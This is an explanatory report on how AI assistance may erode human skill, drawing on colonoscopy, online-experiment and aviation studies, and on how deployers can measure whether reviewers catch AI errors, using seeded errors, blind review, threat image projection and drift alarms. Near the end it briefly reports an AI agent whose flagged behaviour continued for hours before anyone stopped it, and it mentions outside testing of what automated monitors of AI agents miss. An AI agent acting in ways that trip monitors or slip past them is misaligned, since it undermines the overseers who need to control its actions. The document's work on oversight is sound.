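The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent although only 19 people performed them. If the fall reflects lost skill, a clinic whose AI broke down would find adenomas in about 224 of every 1,000 patients instead of 284.

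A before-and-after comparison also can't exclude the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have looked more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

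The patients may have differed too. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences between the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks some differences probably remained. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points, as one would expect if those centres had merely had an unusually good three months before.

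Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If only their unaided skill had changed, one would expect AI to have kept the rate at 28.4% or raised it. The lower rate suggests that something affected all colonoscopies in the second period, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already deskilled.

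In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other work, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure this other work, so it cannot show whether such a shift happened. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

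### Studies that found no deskilling

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on known characteristics. They grouped the doctors by starting detection rate and kept a running total of how far each group's results were above or below expectation. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started at 25% or higher improved, and those who had started lower showed no significant change.

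This is evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its research team.

In the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas when working without AI, and they found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

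The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors were unlikely to have overlooked them because of AI. The researchers think the patients examined without AI probably had more cancers to begin with.

The counts support them on high-grade adenomas, the growths that are closer to becoming cancer. The reply gives the rate as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72 in groups of 2,356 patients each, or 3.4% and 3.1%. The published percentages seem to be shares of the growths found, so finding many more small growths with AI would lower the percentage even if doctors missed nothing serious. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss as chance, though it may well come from differences between the patients. The exchange is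 about whether AI-assisted colonoscopy finds the right growths, and it has little bearing on whether doctors lose skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory result. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. By the same calculation as for the Polish study, these rates are compatible with anything from a gain of 2.7 percentage points to a loss of 4.9.

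Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. The final rate was not significantly different from the initial rate after adjustment, and some of these doctors did very few colonoscopies in the final phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A temporary decline might disappear once people know that they have to find everything themselves. The problem would then be more one of attention than of lost skill, and performance could recover during a long outage but might still be worse on the first day.

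The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), measured the effect of making AI available at hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration, which chose at random which sites got it first. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without it. This is strong evidence that making AI available helps doctors find adenomas. But the researchers had no record of whether AI was on during each colonoscopy, so they could not measure how well doctors at the AI sites did without it.

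| Study | What it compared | Does it measure unaided skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopies without AI, before and after AI arrived | Yes, but with no comparison centres |
| Okumura and colleagues | Trends over three years, with and without AI | Yes, in the colonoscopies without AI, though doctors may have been improving anyway |
| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before, during and after using AI | Yes, but only once they had stopped using AI |
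| Dominitz and colleagues | Hospitals with and without AI available | No |

The hospital network has since decided to buy AI for all its sites, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. That is a reasonable response to the results, but it leaves no sites without AI for comparison. To find out whether its doctors are losing skill, the network would now have to switch AI off for some colonoscopies and record the results.

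In an October 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, these studies do not establish that AI deskills experienced endoscopists, but they are too small or too indirect to rule it out. Deployers therefore have good reason to measure how well endoscopists perform without AI, but the evidence does not justify withholding a system that helps patients.

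There is even less evidence on beginners. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes an editorial on the veterans' study that warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later results for endoscopists who had trained with AI than for those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so one gifted trainee could have decided the outcome.

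### Experiments that take the help away

Outside medicine, researchers can assign AI help at random and then withdraw it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 1,222 people recruited online. One group could ask GPT-5 for answers to a series of problems, but lost access without warning for the last three. The other group worked without AI throughout. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and they could skip any problem.

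| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it, because weak participants could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

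In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved, so up to half of the gap may come from people giving up, and the rest from wrong answers. The group without AI had just practised on a series of similar problems, which the other group could hand to GPT-5. This difference in practice is a more plausible explanation than people forgetting how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the effect is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

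The effect seems to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately, so they do not know whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over months of use.

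*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested, as a remedy, feedback that encouraged people to think about when to hand work to the assistant. People who received this feedback handed over less, and their later unaided scores were close to, but no higher than, those of people who had never had AI.

Two further experiments show why a manager should not judge unaided skill from results with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who asked had been faster with AI than they were without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players did better at a board game with AI help but had no reliable advantage once it was removed. Players who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a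 correlation of −0.31). The assisted group nevertheless rated their unaided play more highly than players who had never had AI rated theirs.

### How aviation keeps manual flying alive

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than hospitals. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines, says that pilots on average control the aircraft by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually takeoff and landing, and that analyses of accidents and incidents have identified declining manual skill as a vulnerability. The guidance is not binding, but US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

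The FAA wants airlines to permit and encourage manual flying on ordinary passenger flights. Pilots should, at least periodically, fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. They should also practise with different parts of the automation switched off, for example with the autopilot off but the automatic throttle on. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

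Both this guidance and the FAA's earlier *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advise against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A quota could push a tired crew to fly by hand in bad weather on the last day of the month. But if the captain decides when to fly by hand, the pilots who most need practice may avoid it, so the FAA also recommends regular checks of each pilot's manual flying.

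Those checks should include surprises, because pilots know the standard exercises well and may do better in them than their general skill would suggest. The FAA's example of a surprise is an approach flown by sight from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust, the guidance bars on the display or help from air traffic control. The FAA also distinguishes handling the controls from thinking through the situation, because accident reports show a pattern of errors in abnormal events caused by weak thinking skills. A hospital could neglect thinking skills in the same way if it had nurses practise filling in a paper chart but not deciding which patient is deteriorating.

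Some people get less practice than the average suggests. Long flights carry extra pilots who may rarely be at the controls for a landing, and the FAA asks airlines to make sure these pilots get regular turns. Hospitals have similar cases, such as a doctor who works only on days when the AI is on.

### A schedule for one endoscopy team

Suppose six endoscopists perform 3,600 colonoscopies a year. They find adenomas in 40% of patients without AI and 44% with it, a gain similar to the one in the veterans' study. The schedule below is an illustration that nobody has tested.

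The team first decides which skills need protection. Endoscopists who use AI still steer the camera, expose the lining and remove growths by hand every working day, so they keep practising those skills. But they may lose the habit of searching the whole picture themselves and the ability to judge whether a spot the AI has marked is a growth.

| Part of the schedule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 900 colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrives, with each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, and the time spent looking |
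| Unaided share | 10% of colonoscopies (360 a year), on whole days that software picks at random |
| Individual check | A test on recorded videos every six months, without AI |
| Trigger for retraining | An unaided detection rate 5 points or more below the baseline over the last 360 unaided colonoscopies |
| Retraining | Two weeks without AI alongside a colleague who points out missed growths, then a new video test |

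If the team picks the unaided days at random, endoscopists can't save easy patients for them. If it excludes high-risk patients from those days, it has to exclude similar patients from the baseline too, or the unaided detection rate will seem to fall even if the endoscopists' skill hasn't changed. A team that already uses AI can no longer record a true baseline, but it can measure unaided performance now and watch for further decline.

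If skill stayed the same, the trigger would still go off by chance in about one year in twenty. If the true rate fell by 6 points, as in Poland, the trigger would detect the fall about 63% of the time, and it would detect a 10-point fall about 95% of the time. One endoscopist's 60 unaided colonoscopies are far too few to judge that person's skill, because the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The video test helps assess individuals at no risk to patients, though it cannot show whether they move the camera carefully enough.

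If performance without AI drops, the team should check performance with AI over the same period before retraining anyone. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing the two separately. If both have dropped, the patients or the workload may have changed. If only unaided performance has dropped, lost skill or attention is a more likely cause.

Under this schedule, if the detection rate is 4 percentage points lower without AI, about 14 of the 360 people examined without it each year would have an adenoma missed that AI would have helped to find. Many of those adenomas would be small and might never become cancer, but some could.

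Missing adenomas in these 14 patients is hard to justify by outages alone. If the AI fails on five working days a year, a 6-point loss of skill would mean missed adenomas in about four of the 72 patients examined on those days. To make up for the other ten, practice would also have to raise detection by about a third of a percentage point when the AI is on. That is plausible, because an alert endoscopist notices growths that the software misses, but nobody has measured it. After two years without a decline, the team could reduce the share of practice to 5%, which would halve the number of patients with adenomas missed during practice but make a later decline harder to detect.

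### When to let a skill go

Staff can reasonably let a skill go if the work can wait until the system is repaired and nobody needs the skill to check the system's output. An insurer's staff need not practise adding up invoices by hand, since a second program can check the sums and a day's delay does little harm. The endoscopy team could also postpone most colonoscopies for a few days during an outage, but outages are not the only concern.

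A skill is worth keeping when someone must use it within seconds or minutes, as pilots do, or when it is the only way to notice that the system is wrong. For example, claims reviewers who can no longer decide a claim from the file cannot oversee a system that recommends decisions, even if the system rarely goes down.

Sometimes a deployer needs only a few people to keep a skill. A hospital group might have one team that regularly works without AI and can teach the others, as long as it can reach every site in time. Keeping such a team also makes the decision to automate easier to reverse if the provider goes out of business or a new version performs badly.

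Once a deployer decides to let a skill go, it should replace manual work in its fallback plan with another option, such as postponing cases, sending them to another site or switching to a second system. It should do this while some people can still do the task by hand, because they can tell whether the new fallback works.

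## Checking in service whether operators catch errors

A reviewer who can decide claims well without the system may still miss its errors when busy. Tests of unaided skill cannot reveal this, so the deployer has to measure oversight during ordinary work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but in which the reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends testing for that capacity explicitly.

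### What a low override rate can mean

The easiest figure to collect is how often people override the system. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to judge how likely domestic violence is to recur. According to the EDPS, outside auditors found that officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time. The officers may have agreed because the system was right or because they had stopped checking its recommendations.

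In the earlier notation (*p* for the system's accuracy, *a* for the share of correct advice kept and *r* for the share of errors caught):

override rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Very different situations can produce the same 5%.

| Situation | System accuracy | Correct advice kept | Errors caught | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override only the errors, and all of them | 95% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
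| Reviewers override one case in 20, whether or not the advice is right | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| Reviewers catch a quarter of a weak system's errors | 80% | 100% | 25% | 5% | 85% |

The override rate depends on three unknowns, so a deployer cannot tell from it alone whether the system is good or the reviewers are missing errors. The deployer can measure *r*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by giving them cases that it knows contain errors. If they catch nearly all of the errors, a low override rate probably means that the system is good. If they miss most of them, they have stopped looking or cannot recognise errors. An independent check of a random sample of cases then gives *p*, the system's error rate.

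*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the operator's override rate with the system's measured error rate. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a system with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That conclusion is unreliable when the operator has handled few cases. If a system is wrong 0.5% of the time, an operator has a 61% chance of encountering no errors in 100 cases.

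### Five measures, from strongest to weakest

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Catch rate = seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors shown | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Blind second review | Missed-error rate = wrong final decisions found ÷ decisions reviewed again | Takes many cases when errors are rare |
| First and final decisions | Harmful switching = right first answers changed to wrong ones ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice | People may enter a careless first answer |
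| Review time | Time ratio = median time on hard cases ÷ median time on easy cases | An open file is not proof of reading |
| Override rate | Recommendations overridden ÷ recommendations shown | Cannot separate a good system from an inattentive reviewer |

Seeded errors come first because the deployer knows the right answer in advance and can choose how many to use. As in the training test, the deployer also needs control cases, in which the recommendation is known to be correct. The false override rate is the share of control cases shown that reviewers overturn.

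Good seeded errors are hard to write. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Their first set was too basic to tell the models apart. They made some of the harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Human reviewers also need to notice what is missing, so an insurer might seed a claim that lacks a required document.

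In a blind second review, another person decides the case from the original evidence without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. If the two disagree, a third person settles it. The sample must include accepted recommendations, since any errors the first reviewer missed are among them. This method uses real errors, so it is the best check on whether the seeded errors were realistic, but it misses any mistake that both people make.

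Checking also takes time, because it takes many audits to show that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard result to audits of AI-drafted work: after *k* audits with no errors, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*. An insurer would therefore need about 300 clean audits to show that fewer than 1% of its final decisions are wrong.

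Comparing the decisions people recorded before and after seeing the AI's advice shows how the advice changed their minds. The deployer should calculate helpful switching, the share of wrong first decisions that people corrected after receiving correct advice. This requires knowing the right decision, so it works best on cases that have been through a blind review or an appeal.

Review time is useful mainly when compared with the difficulty of the claim. An operator who spends 20 seconds on a one-page claim may have checked it properly, but if they also spend 20 seconds on a 40-page claim, they have not read it. The deployer should compare operators on claims of similar length and type, because otherwise those who get the simple ones will look careless.

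### Threat images in airport X-ray screening

Airport baggage screening is the longest-running example of seeded errors. QinetiQ, which produced *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, has supported the UK's regulated scheme for over 20 years.

Threat image projection (TIP) software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has a limited time to flag it. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message appears if the screener catches or misses a projected image. A different message appears if the screener flags a bag with no projected image, in which case the suspicious object may be real.

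Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give three reasons for using threat image projection. Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and projected images make them less rare. The messages give screeners feedback, which they almost never get from ordinary screening. The software also records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected images they flag. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before going back to work.

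In the same study, 51 screeners at one European airport rated a sample of 600 images for realism. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly or because no terrorist would hide it there (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). They judged 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into a bag.

The airport's hit rate was 88%, which probably overstates how many real threats its screeners would catch. If they caught every unrealistic image, and these made up 34% of the total, they caught about 82% of the rest ((0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66). Even realistic images may be easier to spot than a carefully disguised bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the hit rate better suited to comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well in certification tests.

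The evidence that TIP improves the detection of real threats is mostly indirect, because real bombs are too rare at checkpoints for anyone to count how many more of them screeners catch as a result of TIP. Studies have found that people miss rare targets and that feedback helps performance. The 1993 flight-simulation experiment, in which people monitored automation better when its failure rate varied, also fits the theory, but it did not test airport screening.

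A programme can also deteriorate unnoticed. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* reported that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP results in 2013. At some airports, TIP had been off for an extended period because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, and it did not analyse national trends. GAO later recorded that the TSA had issued new data-collection procedures in October 2016.

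Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint, cover the whole procedure, not just the screen. But when a contractor repeated the TSA's local covert tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of the airports did worse than in the tests run by local staff. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, partly because small airports struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

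*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that US rules similarly require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. It found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' activity inside AI companies, although outside testers have planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors miss.

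### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors. If *x* is the observed catch rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs between:

[*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If operators catch 16 of 20 errors, this gives a range of about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. Both catch rates are 80%, but only the second result would satisfy a deployer that wants to be confident of a rate above 70%.

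In the insurance example, each of four reviewers might get one seeded error a day. After a month of 20 working days, the insurer would have 20 results for each person and 80 for the team. That is enough to judge roughly how the team is doing, but not to rank its members. The interval for a reviewer who caught 12 of 20 would be about 39% to 78%, which overlaps heavily with that of a colleague who caught 16.

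A deployer that tests many people is also likely to see some of them score badly by chance. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 3% chance of catching 12 or fewer out of 20 errors. Among ten such reviewers, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 28%. A rule that sent anyone below 65% for retraining would regularly pick out people who were no worse than their colleagues. Research on airport screeners suggests using about 100 challenging projected images before judging an individual.

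To plan a sample, the deployer can use:

*n* = *z*²*x*(1 − *x*) ÷ *m*²

Here *m* is the acceptable margin of error. At an expected catch rate of 80%, a margin of 10 points requires about 62 seeded errors, and a margin of 5 points requires about 246. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a team's catch rate from 80% to 70%, the insurer would need about 290 seeded errors in each period, or more than three and a half months' worth.

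A team average can hide a struggling member. If three reviewers each catch 23 of 25 errors and the fourth catches 11, the team has caught 80 of 100. The interval for the fourth reviewer's catch rate is about 27% to 63%, entirely below the team's 80%, so in this case 25 errors are enough to justify a conversation with that reviewer.

### How rare errors change behaviour

People who seldom meet an error tend to demand stronger evidence before they report one. Their catch rate then falls even if they can tell right from wrong as well as before. Signal detection theory separates ability from caution with the measure *d*′:

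*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here *z*() converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct advice has a *d*′ of about 2.5. So does one who catches 60% and wrongly overrides 1.3%. A reviewer who moves from the first pair of figures to the second has become more reluctant to object, so teaching them more about claims is unlikely to help. Seeding errors more often, with feedback, would address that reluctance.

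Checking less can even be rational. In Lijo's model of a person checking AI drafts, checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds:

*κ* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Here, measured in minutes, *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* is the loss from an error that gets through and *R* is the time it takes to repair an error. With *κ* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. But a reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss from an error (*c* = 60) has a threshold of 10%, and so has little personal reason to check a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

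Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when it had the true rate, and it missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no people, but it is a reason not to tell reviewers that a system is more accurate than it is.

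Seeding may raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers meet errors more often. If a reviewer handles 75 claims a day and the system is wrong on 1% of them, one seeded error a day more than doubles the number of errors they see. A deployer that stops seeding therefore cannot assume the last measured rate will hold.

### Monitoring the system for drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's inputs or performance after it enters service. Operators are badly placed to detect it. Few participants in the heart-sound trial said without being asked that the AI was failing, and each reviewer at work sees only a small share of the cases.

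Suppose that 2% of an insurer's claims come from people who rent out their homes, and the system's error rate on these claims rises from 5% to 15%. A reviewer who handles 75 claims a day sees about 30 such claims a month, so the errors among them rise from one or two to four or five. The insurer handles 1,200 claims a day in total, so it receives 480 such claims a month, and the errors among them rise from 24 to 72. Auditing all 480 would show the increase clearly and take 32 hours at four minutes each. If the insurer audited only a quarter of them, it could still expect to find 18 errors instead of 6. A random sample of all claims would include too few from this group.

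Changes in the inputs are quicker to detect because nobody has to work out the right answers. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which a model read scanner and smartphone images of the same 100 slides of thyroid cells. Its AUROC was 0.978 with the scanner images and 0.895 with the smartphone images. Training it on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960. A laboratory that let staff photograph slides by phone could make its system perform worse without changing the software or the patients.

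A deployer can compare each input with a baseline month, using the share of missing values and a summary such as the population stability index. This index is the sum of (*new share* − *old share*) × ln(*new share* ÷ *old share*) over the categories. If phone photographs rise from 20% to 40% of an insurer's documents, the index is 0.20. By a convention from credit scoring, values below 0.1 count as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. A high index means only that the inputs have changed, so the next step is to test accuracy on the new kind of document.

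To monitor the system's error rate, the insurer could have someone decide 100 random claims a week without seeing the system's recommendations. If the system is normally wrong on 5% of claims, it would be reasonable to set an alarm to go off at 12 or more errors in a week. Chance alone would set it off about once in four and a half years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would have about a 30% chance of going off each week, so the insurer would typically wait three or four weeks for it. A larger sample would shorten the wait.

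Deployers can learn more from overrides by pooling them. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reason. One reviewer's note that "the date was misread" looks like a one-off, but 40 such notes in the week after an update point to a fault. If everyone's override rate jumps at once, the system or its inputs have probably changed, whereas a change in only one person's rate is more likely to come from that person or the cases they get.

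### Triggers and actions

The deployer should set its triggers before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad month. The settings below are examples for the insurer.

| Trigger | First check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates fall towards the end of a spell of reviewing | Compare early and late results for the whole team | Add breaks or rotate tasks |
| The upper end of one person's interval is below 70% | Were that person's cases harder or more numerous? | Retraining, then a new test before they review alone |
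| The whole team's catch rate falls by 10 points | Workload, display and recent updates | Fewer cases for each reviewer, or a changed display |
| False alarms rise while the system catches no more real problems | Base rate and inputs | A new threshold, tested silently first |
| A weekly audit finds 12 or more errors | Which claims, and since when? | Manual decisions for the affected claims; report to the provider |
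| An error could cause serious harm and may recur | Can anyone contain it today? | Suspension; report to the provider and, where the law requires it, the regulator |

Breaks are the easiest measure to introduce, but how often operators need them isn't settled. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period.

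Suspending an AI system depends on having another way to do the work. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the fallback will run while developers fix the fault, and moving to manual review if performance falls outside the set tolerance. For high-risk uses, this preparation is more than good practice because the EU AI Act imposes duties to suspend a risky system and report it.

Someone also has to act quickly once a problem is flagged. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the delay from a problem to its detection, from detection to review and from review to remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, automated monitoring flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A deployer that recorded only the time to first review would have counted this as a success. A surge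 of flags can also overwhelm review teams. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week, and at that pace 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear.

### Surveillance, gaming, trust and errors in real work

A system that logs every decision, its timing and its accuracy can easily become a tool for watching staff. This is a serious concern because the people who need to admit uncertainty have the most to fear from such records. The deployer should tell staff and their representatives what it collects and why, delete detailed timings once it has used them, and report results for the team by default. It should look at an individual's results only when there are enough of them, and show them to that person first. It should not use individual results to set pay or production targets.

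Testing can also make people perform worse. After screeners complained that its annual test caused needless anxiety, the TSA spread the test over the year and allowed practice runs. Pass rates then rose, though an easier test would also have raised them.

Reviewers can game seeded errors by learning to recognise them. A screener might look for badly merged images instead of weapons, and colleagues might warn one another when a test is under way. Managers also have a motive to choose easy errors to improve the results. As safeguards, deployers can use errors the system really made, change the set often, time the tests at random and have people outside the team run them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises treating the test set as sensitive. The TSA reassesses images that screeners often miss, which is sensible if the images are unrealistic, but a deployer should never remove a realistic error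 merely because it lowers the score.

Some tests would damage trust more than others. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This could show whether reviewers give in under pressure, but it punishes them for disagreeing, which oversight depends on. Seeded errors followed quickly by feedback seem better for routine use. Staff should know that the programme exists but not which cases are tests, and a single miss should lead to an explanation, not discipline. As in training, staff should also see the system's real error rate.

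The most serious objection is that a seeded error might take effect. A projected gun does no harm because it exists only on the screen and the software reveals it at once. An insurer can get nearly the same protection by seeding fictitious claims that its payment system cannot pay, and telling reviewers that a claim was fictitious as soon as they decide on it. It must also keep these claims out of its statistics and any data that the provider uses to retrain the system. The seeded claims take each reviewer only four minutes a day.

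A fake emergency in a hospital could draw a nurse away from a real one, and a false reading in a cockpit could cause an accident. Where a test could delay help or change what happens to someone, the deployer should use a simulator or closed cases, even though operators may be more alert there than at work. Blind second review of finished cases can then show how many real errors operators still miss.
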